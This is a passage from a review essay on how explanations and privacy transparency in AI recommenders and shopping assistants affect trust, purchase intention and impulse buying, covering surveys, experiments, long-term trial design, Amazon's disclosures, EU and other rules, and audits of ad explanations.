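Neither link was statistically significant among people with low literacy. Perhaps people who understand AI are better at turning a judgement about it into a decision. They may also have answered more carefully, but that should have strengthened the link between usefulness and purchase intention too, and this link hardly changed with literacy. Zhuo and colleagues did not test whether literacy affects how much trust people gain from an explanation. In the headset and T-shirt experiment, which tested something similar, the gain was larger among people who said they knew more about recommenders.

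### Ads based on conversations with AI

The survey of social-media shoppers in Jordan, *When AI Conversations Become Advertising Data*, used an imagined chat and ad, and its model puts privacy concern before trust instead of beside it. Two chains run from personalisation to purchase intention:

- through the ad's value to the shopper, then trust: 0.484 × 0.370 × 0.573 = +0.103
- through privacy concern, then trust: 0.200 × −0.330 × 0.573 = −0.038

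The benefit is nearly three times as large as the drawback. The researchers had expected personalisation to raise privacy concern less among people who thought the platform was transparent. The estimated change was +0.030, which was in the opposite direction and not statistically significant. But the link between the ad's value and trust was stronger among people who thought the platform was transparent. It was about 0.47 for people who rated transparency one standard deviation above average and 0.27 for those one standard deviation below. Openness might have caused this difference, but the data would look the same if people rated the platform as more open because they trusted it.

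The model accounts for 33% of the variation in purchase intention, all of it through trust, which people rated in the same sitting. It was much worse at predicting answers it had not been fitted to, with squared errors only 1% to 3% smaller than those from predicting the average every time. This is probably because these predictions start from ratings that come before trust in the model, such as personalisation, and can't use the trust ratings.

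### Reassurance and impulse buying

More trust and a stronger intention to buy may not be good for shoppers, who may be better off hesitating. Qiu, Bashir and colleagues (2026), in *A dual-process psychological model of impulse buying in digital commerce*, surveyed 564 consumers in China in August 2025. Half saw screenshots of a livestream, where a host sells products in real time, and half saw an ordinary online marketplace. Participants rated the platform's safeguards (how transparent it seemed and how little it seemed to intrude on their privacy) and their own inclination to buy on impulse.

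In the livestream group, a rating of the safeguards one standard deviation higher went directly with a 0.398 higher intention to buy on impulse, and there was an indirect link of 0.036 through people's confidence in their decision. For the marketplace group, the reported differences between the groups imply a direct link of about 0.22 and an indirect link of about 0.07 through confidence. The direct link is therefore about three times as large as the indirect one, although Qiu and colleagues describe safeguards in marketplaces as working mainly through confidence. The difference between the livestream and marketplace groups' direct links was not statistically significant in a two-tailed test (p = 0.10).

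Qiu and colleagues suggest that safeguards encourage impulse buying by making people feel safe. If they are right, a privacy notice could lead people to buy things for a poor reason. A promise to delete shoppers' images when they close the page is a good reason to switch on the camera, but it isn't a reason to buy a jacket. A shopper who feels reassured about their data might forget to check the sleeve length and buy one that doesn't fit. In Tintarev and Masthoff's terms, the notice would be persuasive without being effective. Qiu and colleagues didn't ask about regret or returns, and some unplanned purchases turn out well, so their study can't show whether reassurance harmed anyone.

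The link between low privacy intrusion and impulse buying may also come partly from how the questionnaire measured them. Qiu and colleagues used a ratio that approaches 1 when two sets of questions can't be told apart. They say every value was below the limit of 0.85, but the value for low privacy intrusion and unplanned buying in their livestream table is 0.856. Unplanned buying was less closely related to the other two parts of the impulse-buying measure, at 0.578 and 0.512, which makes that measure a weak basis for advice to shops.

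### Perceived and actual transparency

These surveys measure *perceived transparency*, which is how open a shop seems to the person answering. *Actual transparency* is what the shop discloses and whether it is true. The two can differ greatly. In the Jordanian survey, the scenario contained no disclosure, yet participants rated whether the platform had "clearly explained" its use of AI conversations. Their transparency ratings averaged 4.0 out of 7 and varied slightly more than any other rating in the study. Everyone had read the same scenario, so the variation must have come from differences between participants, such as their experience of other platforms or a general liking for AI.

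*How GAI Shapes Travelers’ Booking Decisions* (2026), a study of AI-written hotel reviews, argues that perceived transparency depends on what a provider discloses, but more on whether the user can understand it. By that reasoning, a shop could publish every detail of its ranking software and still seem secretive to most customers. Conversely, in the film experiment by Ahmad and colleagues, people gave a high transparency rating to reasons the researchers had made up.

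An experiment can connect what a site discloses with how transparent people think it is. *To Tell or Not to Tell*, the AR shopping study, changed what the site disclosed and found that this affected people by changing how transparent they thought the site was. A survey covers only the second step, from perceived transparency to people's responses, so at best it shows what might happen if shoppers came to feel better informed. To predict the effect of a mandatory notice, a regulator also needs to know whether the notice would make shoppers feel better informed.

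### Answers from the same questionnaire

Surveys of this kind often assume that transparency affects trust through other opinions. Tsai (2026), in *AI-Driven E-Commerce data*, reports that transparency improved perceived fairness, trust and purchase intention among 416 online consumers. *The Impact of AI Perceived Transparency on Trust in AI Recommendations* (2025) studies health apps, with fairness and control as the steps between transparency and trust. Both models are plausible, but trust could also come first, since people who trust a company tend to think that it is fair and that they have some control. One such link did not appear in *AI-based virtual try-on technology and the activation of green psychological mechanisms* (2026), where feedback about size or fit after a virtual try-on didn't significantly increase people's sense of control.

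A person's mood or habit of giving generous ratings can affect all their answers in a questionnaire, making unrelated answers correlate. This is called *common method bias*. Suppose the three ratings of the outdoor shop had no real connection, but a general tendency to agree accounted for 30% of the variation in each. Every pair of ratings would then correlate at 0.3. In a model that also included a direct path from transparency to purchase intention, the estimated paths would be 0.30 from transparency to trust and 0.23 from trust to purchase intention, giving an indirect effect of 0.07. With 500 shoppers, both paths would easily reach statistical significance, and the researchers could report that trust mediates the effect of transparency on purchase intention even though transparency had no effect.

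Researchers check for this. Zhuo and colleagues added a general factor that could influence every answer, and the fit barely improved. The Jordanian survey included statements about attractive website design, which should have little to do with privacy or trust, and adjusting for these answers hardly changed the coefficients. These checks may catch a habit of agreeing with everything, but they can easily miss a bias that affects only some ratings. Someone who is enthusiastic about AI might rate an assistant as more transparent, more useful and more trustworthy without caring about web design. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that their check can't rule out every bias of this kind.

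### Who answers, and what they say they would buy

All three of the main surveys left out people whose answers might have been different.

- Zhuo and colleagues shared an open link on the Chinese apps WeChat and QQ, so they couldn't count how many people ignored it. About 72% of their participants had at least a bachelor's degree.
- The Jordanian survey required people to know something about AI tools such as ChatGPT, which may have excluded many who avoid them because of privacy worries.
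- Everyone in Qiu and colleagues' sample was between 18 and 35.

Some participants may also have hurried. Zhuo and colleagues removed questionnaires completed in less than two minutes, but a participant who spent just over three seconds on each of the 37 statements would still have been included.

None of the three surveys recorded a purchase. Zhuo and colleagues' participants used a real assistant in a real shop, but the researchers asked them only what they intended to buy. The Jordanian survey scored purchase intention from four statements, including one about clicking on the ad and another about buying if the product matched the person's needs. Many people could agree with both and never buy anything from an ad.

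### Surveys and experiments compared

In both surveys and experiments, the same feature could seem useful and intrusive at once, as personalisation did in the surveys and AR did in one experiment. Perceived transparency was also linked to trust in both, though less consistently in the experiments. The Jordanian survey did not find that openness eased privacy concern. Similarly, a more transparent AI system in the sleep-app experiment did not make people more willing to share data. In the AR experiment, however, openness made people feel better protected.

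The surveys' largest coefficients, such as the 0.573 between trust and purchase intention in Jordan, measure how closely one opinion is linked to another. Nizette and colleagues' health-plan experiment found similar links between people's ratings, ranging from 0.53 to 0.66. But randomly assigning people to a longer explanation instead of a short one raised assurance by only 0.28 standard deviations. The strong links therefore come from comparing answers within a questionnaire.

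The units also make survey results look larger than they are. A path coefficient gives the change in an outcome associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in how transparent or understandable a shop seems, and a single message rarely makes that much difference. The longer health-plan explanation improved people's sense of understanding by 0.25 standard deviations. If an explanation did the same for Taobao's assistant, and the indirect link of 0.118 were entirely causal, purchase intention would rise by 0.25 × 0.118, or about 0.03 standard deviations. This is consistent with the live trials, in which Netflix's explanations changed viewing by a fraction of a percent and the French robo-adviser's chart made no detectable difference.

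## What is known about effects over weeks and months

Most of the effects described so far are immediate. Participants in the online experiments usually read an explanation once and rated it within minutes, and surveys asked people only to predict their future use. On live platforms, the reward-site test lasted two weeks and Netflix's lasted five. The French robo-adviser's trial ran for 105 days but recorded little more than one decision per client. The results are also averages over each test, so they don't show whether an effect faded or grew.

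There appears to be no published trial in which a shop explained its recommendations to a random half of its customers and checked months later who was still buying. The evidence comes from people who followed advice on quizzes and house hunting, and from users of a short-video app.

### Four ways an effect could change

Shoppers may stop noticing a message they see every day, an effect called habituation. If an explanation raises clicks by 5% the first time someone sees it, and each later viewing has 80% of the effect of the one before, the increase falls to 0.7% by the tenth viewing. A test that covered the first ten viewings would report an average increase of 2.2%, more than three times what the shop could expect from then on.

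Shoppers may learn over time whether the explanations are right. For example, someone who reads that a jacket is waterproof has to buy it and wear it in the rain to find out.

People who dislike how a shop uses their data may decide they can't change it and resign themselves to it. They would then complain less, even though they were no less concerned about their privacy.

Explanations may change the recommender as well as the shopper. If the explanation "because you viewed waterproof trousers" gets more people to click on jackets, software that learns from clicks will recommend more jackets, including to people who no longer read the explanations.

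Each process would leave a different pattern in a shop's data.

| | While the shop shows the message | After the shop removes it | Most useful clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The effect shrinks with each viewing, however good the advice | Little or nothing remains | New wording or a break revives the effect |
| Learning | The effect grows if the advice is good and shrinks or reverses if it is poor | Some of the trust gained or lost remains | Changes follow deliveries and returns |
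| Resignation | Opt-outs and complaints fall, but privacy concern stays high | Privacy concern stays high | People act again when they get a control that works |
| Feedback | Recommendations for people with and without the message drift apart | The effect continues until the software learns something else | Resetting the recommender removes the effect |

Several of these processes could happen at once and offset each other. If habituation weakened an explanation's effect as fast as good experiences strengthened it, the shop would see no change.

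### What happened to trust after an error

The longest experiment on explanations and trust discussed here ran for seven working days in summer 2021. Each day, Zafari, de Pagter and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Development and Explainability*, gave 171 people a text about new technology, followed by a five-question quiz. A system called PLANT recommended which parts of the text to study. Participants believed that software chose these parts, but the researchers did.

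PLANT's advice was correct all week for two of the four groups and wrong only on the fourth day for the other two. In each pair, one group could open a short description of how PLANT worked. After the error, the group that had this description also received a notice that one of PLANT's language models had malfunctioned and that the problem had been solved. A button led to more detail, including which passages PLANT should have recommended.

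| Average trust, out of 100 | Day 3 | Day 4 (error) | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct, with explanation | 89.5 | 88.7 | 89.2 |
| Always correct, no explanation | 86.6 | 85.2 | 85.7 |
| One error, with explanation | 83.9 | 73.4 | 84.8 |
| One error, no explanation | 84.7 | 75.8 | 79.7 |

The error lowered trust by about 10 points in both groups that experienced it. By the next day, trust had risen by 11.4 points among people with explanations and by 3.9 among those without, a significant difference (p < 0.05). Zafari and colleagues conclude that their prediction of a greater recovery with explanations was not supported, partly because the two groups' trust on day 5 did not differ significantly (p = 0.19). But they had predicted a larger increase, not a higher final level, so the evidence for a faster recovery is somewhat stronger than their conclusion suggests.

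It is less clear that the explanation caused the recovery. People in that group also learned that the fault had been fixed, which is a good reason to trust the next recommendation even without knowing what went wrong. Including a third group that read only "We have fixed a problem" would have separated the effect of the explanation from the effect of learning about the fix.

When PLANT made no errors, explanations had no detectable effect on trust, either on the first day or over the week. The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, since the standard errors on day 3, for example, suggest an effect between a fall of 3 points and a rise of 9. The gap between the two error-free groups hardly changed from day 3 to day 5, so there is no sign of habituation, although there was little effect that could have faded.

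An explanation may help even if nobody opens it. In 18 interviews and a focus group held after the experiment, several participants said they would want explanations to be available even if they never looked at them. This would matter to shops because a "Why am I seeing this?" link could reassure people who never click on it, even if the explanation behind it was useless. But the evidence is mainly what volunteers said afterwards, and the experiment did not compare people who had an unopened explanation with people who had none.

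Shoppers' trust probably also drops after an error, though perhaps by a different amount. PLANT's users found out about mistakes quickly and lost at most a few 50-cent bonuses, while a shopper may not discover that a jacket leaks until weeks later and may have to pay to return it. The experiment also didn't measure privacy concern, so it can't show how that concern develops.

### Learning from good and bad advice

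*Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) studied house hunting, which is closer to shopping, but did not test explanations. In the study, 201 people completed three sessions in a week. In each session they had to find two homes that met a list of requirements, such as a maximum rent, and could ask a recommender for help. The advice was either right or wrong throughout each session, and the researchers randomly assigned people to one of the eight possible sequences of right and wrong sessions.

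People adjusted their behaviour to the quality of the advice. When the advice was always right, the share who accepted a suggestion after opening it rose from 35% in the first search to 89% in the last. When it was always wrong, the share who asked for a suggestion at all fell from 54% to 29%. Across all groups, people who opened a suggestion accepted it 62% of the time when it was right and 15% when it was wrong, partly because they could check a suggested home against the requirements before submitting it. An online shopper can check a jacket's price this way but has to rely on the shop's description of how it handles heavy rain.

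Trust fell when a bad session followed a good one, but people whose first session was bad and whose next two were good trusted the system more after each session. Good advice in only the first session led to higher average trust over the week than good advice in only the last. With two good sessions out of three, the order made no significant difference. If explanations work the same way, a shop should be especially careful about the first few a new customer sees.

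These trust results leave out the 26 people who never asked for a suggestion. Some of them may have distrusted the system from the start, and they had no chance to learn whether they were right. Shoppers who ignore recommendations would be in the same position.

A smaller experiment suggests that explanations may change what people base their trust on. Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf (2016), in *User Trust in Intelligent Systems*, asked 15 people to label parts of an interview transcript using software that learned from their corrections. Only some of them saw which words had led to each label. The study examined trust over time, but only within a single session of 60 to 90 minutes per person.

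Holliday and colleagues describe in detail two people who saw explanations and two who didn't. With explanations, trust rose and then returned to its starting level as the software seemed to improve and then get worse. Without explanations, trust declined, and both people complained that they couldn't tell how the software made its decisions. The researchers chose these four because their comments were the most revealing, and explanations made no statistically significant difference to overall trust. The study is more useful as a demonstration of method than as evidence that explanations affect trust, because a questionnaire at the end would have missed the rise and fall.

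Learning is likely to be slower in online shopping because shoppers have to wait to find out how a purchase turned out. *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-based Recommendations* used several types of delayed feedback to predict the trust of 53 people over several weeks of visual search tasks. It doesn't cover explanations, but a similar approach could relate a shopper's trust to deliveries and returns.

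### When the recommender learns from the response

The best evidence for feedback comes from a campaign that had the opposite of its intended effect. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies an attempt by a large Chinese short-video app to get users to go to bed. For about a week in spring 2022, the app promoted short videos in which celebrities told viewers it was late and they should sleep. A random 10% of users became more likely to see one of these videos if they opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. Once a user had been shown one, the app stopped promoting them to that user.

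The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the first group used the app 14.75% more at night and 2.18% more overall. Their total use stayed about 0.8% to 1.0% higher through the sixth week after the campaign, and their night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Like the WeChat studies, this analysis treats repeated records as independent. But even if each user's eight daily records in the campaign week were identical, the increase in total use would be more than four times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the result.

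Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some people too few celebrity videos to discover that they liked them. The campaign produced new viewing data, and the software adjusted what it showed next. Several results support this:

- The mix of recommended videos changed for at least eight weeks. The share for games rose by 3.9%, for example, and the share for books fell by 2.4%.
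- Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign tended to gain the most.
- Time spent on live streams, which this recommender did not control, did not change detectably.

The evidence is indirect, because no group used a version of the recommender that had stopped learning. The share of recommended videos that were celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6% in the weeks after the campaign, much less than the share for games did. In almost every category, people also became more likely to watch the videos they were shown. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better matching, but they can't rule out that the celebrities made people like the app more. A week of late nights might also have become a habit, and people may watch different things when they stay up.

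The same mechanism could operate in online shopping, although a reminder to sleep is not an explanation and watching a free video is easier than buying a jacket. If an explanation changes which products people click on, a recommender that learns from those clicks may behave differently long after the shop has removed the text. The shop would then be wrong to assume that ending an unsuccessful test undoes its effects.

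Feedback can also distort experiments, because customers with and without explanations often share one recommender, and clicks from the first group can change what the second group sees. Luo and colleagues think this made the measured effect in the video experiment too small, because both groups' recommendations would have moved in the same direction. They think the distortion was limited, partly because only a tenth of users were in the campaign.

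### Privacy information over time

An experiment could show whether people keep responding to privacy information. *Does Transparency Matter in Opaque Product Markets?* (Aridor and Goldberg, 2025) describes a registered plan to follow between 1,500 and 5,000 people through a browser extension from 28 June to 9 August 2025. One group would get easier access to the privacy policies of websites they used, another would get a summary of each site's practices, and a third would get neither. At the end of the main period, the extension would delete third-party cookies for randomly selected participants.

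Aridor and Goldberg's registered study would record real browsing for six weeks, so it could show whether people avoid a site after learning how it handles data and whether they later go back. The registry entry lists no results or paper. Any results will concern information that researchers supply about whole websites, and a shop's own explanation of one recommendation could have a different effect.

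Evidence from real shoppers suggests that reluctance to share data can ease. *In Privacy We Trust* (Demirci, Israeli and Ascarza, 2025) examines a US app that rewards people for uploading their shopping receipts. After new privacy rules took effect in California and Virginia in 2023, users uploaded more receipts and a wider range of them. The increase was largest among people who had been less inclined to share.

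This would be unexpected if people had simply given up on privacy, since they would have little reason to respond to new protections. But the study concerns laws, which can give people rights as well as information, so it can't show that a better explanation alone would have been enough. The app's users had also already agreed to trade some data for rewards, so shoppers who refuse such apps might react differently.

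### Why shops have not settled the question

Retention is the share of customers who come back and buy again within a set period. If 60% normally do so within six months, a shop might want to know whether explanations raise this to 61%. For a shop with a million customers, that would mean 10,000 more returning buyers. The number of customers it needs in each group is approximately:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.60 × 0.40 + 0.61 × 0.39] ÷ (0.61 − 0.60)² ≈ 37,500

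The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 comes from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the change. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample size.

| Change in retention | Customers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 60% to 65% | 1,500 |
| 60% to 61% | 37,500 |
| 60% to 60.5% | 150,000 |
| 60% to 60.2% | 940,000 |

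Even a one-point rise across all customers may be optimistic. If only one customer in 20 read the explanations, it would require a 20-point rise among those who did.

A small shop doesn't have 75,000 customers to split between two groups. A large platform does, but it would have to keep the test unchanged for months while its designers and engineers wanted to alter the page and update the recommender. Some customers would also see the wrong version because they switched devices or browsed without logging in. If this happened to a tenth of each group, a true difference of 1 point would shrink to 0.8, and the platform would need about 58,600 customers per group instead of 37,500. Companies may prefer to test clicks because that gives an answer in days.

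Researchers who recruit their own participants can lose many of them before a long study ends. Zafari and colleagues first ran their experiment over seven weeks, and only 13 of 75 people finished. They then shortened it to seven days and changed how they paid participants.

Dropouts can also create a false trend. Suppose half of a shop's 100 customers rate their trust at 6 out of 7 and half at 4, for an average of 5. If 20 of the less trusting customers leave, the average among those who remain rises to 5.25, although nobody has become more trusting.

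### A trial that could answer it

A large shop could run a year-long trial with four groups of at least 37,500 existing customers each, all logged in so that they see the same version on every device.

| Group | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 |
|---|---|---|
| A | No explanations | No explanations |
| B | Explanations | Explanations |
| C | Explanations | No explanations |
| D | No explanations | Explanations |

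The main result would be the difference between A and B in the share of customers who bought something in months 7–12 and kept it. The shop should register this measure before the trial starts and count everyone it originally assigned, including people who closed their accounts.

Comparing groups B and D in month 7 would test for habituation, because both would see the same explanations in the same season, but only D would be seeing them for the first time. If D responded more strongly at first and then moved towards B's level, novelty would be the likely reason.

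Group C would show whether any effect continued after the shop removed the explanations. To find out why, the shop would need to train a separate copy of the recommender on each group's clicks, which would also keep one group's clicks from affecting another's recommendations. In month 7, it could switch a random half of C to A's copy. If the effect vanished only for that half, the recommender's feedback from C's clicks had sustained it. If it continued for both halves, the customers had probably changed. Each copy would learn from less data than the shop's usual recommender, so recommendations might be slightly worse for everyone in the trial.

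Testing for learning requires recommendations of different quality. The shop shouldn't give people bad advice on purpose, but it could randomly assign them to its current recommender or a new one it was already considering. To detect a one-point difference in how explanations affect retention under the two recommenders, the shop would need about 75,000 customers in each of the four combinations of recommender and explanation, or 300,000 in all. It could instead run a smaller trial to test for the difference in clicks and returns.

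The shop's records would give weekly counts of clicks, orders, returns, explanations opened and customers who turned off personalisation. Questionnaires at the start and after 1, 3, 6 and 12 months would measure trust, privacy concern and agreement with the statement "Nothing I do changes how this shop uses my data". If agreement rose while concern held steady and fewer customers turned off personalisation, that would suggest customers had become resigned. Each questionnaire should go to a different random sample, because answering questions about privacy may prompt people to read explanations they would otherwise have ignored.

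## What platforms disclose in practice, and how accurate it is

Most experiments made explanations hard to miss. On working services, shoppers usually have to look for them, and what they find tends to be incomplete. Researchers have also tested how people react to explanations much more than whether the explanations on real services are true.

### What Amazon tells its customers

A shopper on Amazon may see a rain jacket labeled "Sponsored", but the label itself does not include the reason the ad appeared. According to Amazon's *EU DSA risk assessment report* (2025), most ads in its European stores are based on the customer's search words or the product page the customer has open.

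Shoppers have to open another page to learn more. On a page online in May 2026, Amazon describes "About You", a profile where customers can see and edit details that shape their recommendations. OLG Bamberg's July 2026 judgment, *Meldebutton „Problem mit einem Produkt“ verstößt gegen DSA* (2026), records where a large shop's German site kept its other explanations in late 2024. The published text omits the shop's name, but Brandstätter (2026) identifies it as Amazon.

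| Feature | Where it is | What it tells the shopper | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | On the ad | Somebody paid for the position | Whether the shopper's own data affected the choice |
| About You (May 2026) | Two clicks away on a computer, three taps in the app | Personal details that Amazon uses, with a way to change them | Why a particular product appears |
| Ranking help page (Germany, late 2024) | Behind a link in the terms and conditions | The main factors behind search results, recommendations and ads | How much each factor counts |
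| Recommendation settings (Germany, late 2024) | In the customer's account, fourth of eight identical-looking links in a box | How to stop recommendations based on past purchases | Whether recommendations based on browsing stop too |

Customers can also ask Alexa for Shopping, Amazon's AI shopping assistant, "What do you know about me?" This is easier than finding a settings page. But the question is about the customer's profile, so the answer needn't explain why a particular product appeared, and the customer can't easily check whether the answer is complete.

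The assistant also uses data from outside the shop. In Amazon's example, someone tells Alexa on an Echo Show, a smart display, that their sourdough starter needs feeding every 12 hours, and Alexa for Shopping can then suggest flour. This isn't eavesdropping, since the person was talking to the device, but some people may not expect a shop to use what they tell it at home.

A customer who read only Amazon's *Recommendations* page wouldn't learn about this flow. That US help page, also online in May 2026, says the company examines what customers have bought, own and have rated, and compares their activity with other people's. It doesn't mention searches, saved lists or conversations with Alexa, all of which the page on About You includes. Amazon's *2026 profiling report annex 1* (2026), written for the European Union, adds products that customers have viewed or put in their basket. All three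 lists could be accurate, since they cover different countries and features, though the *Recommendations* page may be old. But a shopper who found only that page would have good reason to think its list was complete.

Amazon's *Interest-Based Ads*, a notice for US customers, explains that people who opt out of personalised ads will still see ads, but not ones based on their interests.

### Other shops, social media and chatbots

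eBay also explains its recommender on a help page, which was online in May 2026. It says that search results may depend on the search words and the shopper's location, among other things. Like Amazon's ranking page, it describes the system in general and doesn't say why one jacket came first for one person.

Explanations of individual ads are more common on social media and in chatbots, but people usually have to open a panel or menu to read them, as on Facebook and ChatGPT.

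In *Behind the Feed*, Guo and Wei (2026) went through the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn and recorded 210 labels, explanations and controls that referred to recommendations, ads or moderation. For each one, they counted the steps needed to reach it from the post or ad.

| | Recommendations | Ads | All 210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible next to the post or ad | 9% | 36% | 18% |
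| Links to a history, log or archive that people could check | 7% | 25% | 14% |

The median message took two steps to reach. Messages in settings took four, and those in separate help or policy pages took five. Among the messages that let people do something, such as see less of a topic, 86% gave no information about what the change would affect or how long it would last. Amazon's German recommendation settings similarly didn't make clear whether suggestions based on browsing would stop.

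These percentages give a "Sponsored" label that millions of people see each day the same weight as a page that hardly anyone opens, so visible labels probably make up far more than 18% of the messages users see. The apps aren't shops, and Guo and Wei didn't check whether the explanations were accurate.

### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets four duties that matter here. The first two apply to most online platforms, and the other two apply only to very large ones, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

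- **Ad labels.** People must be able to tell at once that something is an ad, whom it is for and who paid. They must also have easy access, from the ad itself, to the main criteria that determined who would see it.
- **Recommenders.** The platform's terms and conditions must give the main criteria behind its recommendations and the reasons for their relative importance.
- **An option without profiling.** Users must be able to choose a version of each recommender that doesn't use personal data to predict what they want. Such a version can still use search words or overall popularity, much like Alibaba's homepage when the company stopped personalising it.
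- **An ad archive.** The platform must keep a public, searchable record of its ads, including the main targeting criteria, for a year after it last shows them.

Amazon challenged the last two requirements in court. In September 2023 the EU's General Court suspended the ad archive requirement but not the duty to offer recommendations without profiling, according to Agence Europe's *DSA, EU General Court confirms Amazon’s obligation to offer recommender systems*. Amazon then lost on the archive too and had to publish one, according to Search Engine Land's *Amazon ordered to publicly share details of ads it serves*. In the main case, *Amazon EU Sarl* (2025), the company asked the General Court to annul its designation as a very large platform or, failing that, the duty to offer an option without profiling. The court dismissed the case in November 2025.

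New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, enforced since November 2025, covers prices rather than recommendations. A business that uses someone's personal data to set their price by algorithm generally has to display this sentence near the price: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The business doesn't have to say which data it used or whether the price went up or down. But the sentence appears where the shopper is deciding, unlike most explanations of recommendations.

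Since March 2022, China's rules on recommendation algorithms have required services to publish the basic principles of their algorithms and to offer either an option that doesn't target personal characteristics or an easy way to turn algorithmic recommendations off. After a campaign by China's internet regulator, Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, opened a website about how its recommender works. The South China Morning Post reports that the site describes how the software tracks likes, follows, shares and viewing time to predict what people want. The regulator has said that platforms improved user choice and transparency, but that some features still weren't working well, according to Yicai Global's *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms*.

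### A court and an auditor on the same shop

The most detailed ruling so far on a shop's explanation is a German one against Amazon. A Bavarian consumer group, Verbraucherzentrale Bayern, objected to Amazon's help page about the default order of search results. The page listed two main factors: "customer actions", such as how often people had bought an item, and information about the item, such as its title, price and description. Amazon said it had chosen these because they best indicated what the customer wanted to buy.

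The consumer group argued that readers couldn't tell whose actions counted, which actions other than purchases mattered, or how the two factors compared. Amazon gave several answers:

- It had counted a factor as important if it helped to produce at least 1% of recommendations.
- No fixed weights existed to publish. The weights changed with, for example, how popular products were in each country, so a search for the 2026 World Cup brought up different items on the French and German sites.
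- More detail would confuse customers and expose trade secrets.
- An independent auditor had approved its approach.

OLG Bamberg sided with the consumer group on this point. It held that a platform explaining why factors matter must also give their weights or, if the weights vary, at least explain how it sets the balance between them. For the rain jacket, it might be enough to say something such as "When many people near you are buying an item, its recent sales count for more than its description." This wouldn't reveal a formula or overwhelm anyone with detail, so Amazon's objections are weaker against the court's standard than against a demand for complete disclosure.

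The court dismissed the consumer group's claim about profiling. The group had complained that people could turn off personalised recommendations only after logging in, and Amazon replied that it didn't show any to people who weren't logged in. The ruling isn't final, because the judges allowed Amazon to appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

KPMG's *EU DSA audit report* (2025) on Amazon covers July 2024 to June 2025, which includes the months that the court examined. Its overall verdict was "Negative", but a single failure is enough for that. KPMG found problems with 7 of 88 requirements, mostly concerning how Amazon handled reports of illegal content and explained restrictions to users. None concerned recommenders or ads. KPMG also found that Amazon's terms gave the required information about content moderation and complaints in clear language and in an accessible place, whereas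 the court later found the terms insufficient on both subjects.

They disagreed partly because they asked different questions. KPMG tested Amazon against the law and against benchmarks that Amazon had supplied, and it took no responsibility for Amazon's interpretation of the law. To check the language, it looked at whether Amazon had a review process and followed it, but it didn't report testing whether customers understood the result. A company can therefore pass such an audit by consistently following a review process that produces an unhelpful page.

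### What the large fines were for

The European Commission's largest fines on shopping platforms concerned the risk of illegal products and had little to do with explanations. In May 2026 it fined Temu €200 million, mainly over how the company had assessed this risk, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA* (2026). In July it fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to assess and reduce similar risks, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026).

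Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026) reports that AliExpress hadn't properly assessed how its recommender and advertising systems made the spread of illegal products worse. Explaining recommendations can't fix this, because an explanation such as "Similar to the helmet you viewed" may be accurate even when both helmets are unsafe. AliExpress called the decision disproportionate and said the Commission had ignored its "sound risk management framework", according to Tech Policy Press' *EU turns to online marketplaces after record AliExpress fine* (2026).

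The Commission has mostly dealt with shops' explanations through binding commitments and requests for information. In June 2025 AliExpress made binding commitments on the transparency of its ads and recommendations, its ad archive and its personalisation options, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*. EUbusiness reports that in July 2024 the Commission asked Amazon for information about its recommenders, the option to avoid profiling and its ad archive.

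National courts have ruled in more detail on what people see on the screen. In March 2026 a German court ordered TikTok to change parts of its website's recommender because they weren't accessible or user-friendly enough, as Brandstätter's *TikTok must change web-based recommender and reporting tools, German court rules* (2026) reports. The same month, another court considered whether a ten-second notice was enough to label paid advertising in YouTube videos. It ruled that Google must not publish influencers' videos unless they make the advertising and the client sufficiently clear, according to GvW's *Platform operators must ensure transparent advertising disclosure in influencer videos* (2026).

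### Comparing explanations with the real reasons

An auditor has to know the real reason an ad was shown to tell whether its explanation is true. For *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues therefore bought Facebook ads and targeted them at volunteers who had installed a browser extension that collected the "Why am I seeing this?" message for each ad. They could then compare the message with the targeting they had chosen.

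Facebook's explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Some mentioned traits that the advertiser hadn't specified. When an advertiser combined several traits, Facebook revealed at most one of them, usually the most common. An advertiser could therefore hide a sensitive trait by combining it with a more common one. Suppose a jacket maker aimed an ad at people who liked hiking and had recently separated from a partner. If far more people liked hiking, the explanation would usually mention only that.

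Facebook has since changed its panel, so the old error rates can't be applied to the current one. The method is still useful for studying online shops. A jacket seller on Amazon, for example, knows which keywords they bid on and could compare those with what Amazon tells the customer.

Recommendations are harder to audit because outsiders don't choose the targeting. Auditors could instead create pairs of new accounts that differ in one respect. In an invented example, one account in each of 200 pairs views waterproof trousers, and the shop then shows 150 of those accounts a jacket "because you viewed waterproof trousers". If the shop also shows the jacket to 140 of the accounts that didn't view the trousers, viewing them made the difference in only about 10 of the 150 cases. But new accounts have little history, so the result might not hold for regular customers.

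Outside audits of shops don't always look at explanations. *Auditing Amazon Recommender Systems* (Bouchaud and Çetin, 2024) stud ​ies how recommendations in Amazon's bookstore might affect public debate. This work can show what a recommender promotes, but not whether Amazon describes the recommender accurately.

### How many people look or opt out

The number of steps matters because people can give up at each one. If one in five shoppers continued at each step, 4% would reach a message two steps away and 0.16% would reach a setting four steps away. The real rate probably varies from step to step. Guo and Wei counted the steps but did not measure how many people took them. Companies have the records that would show how often customers open their explanations.

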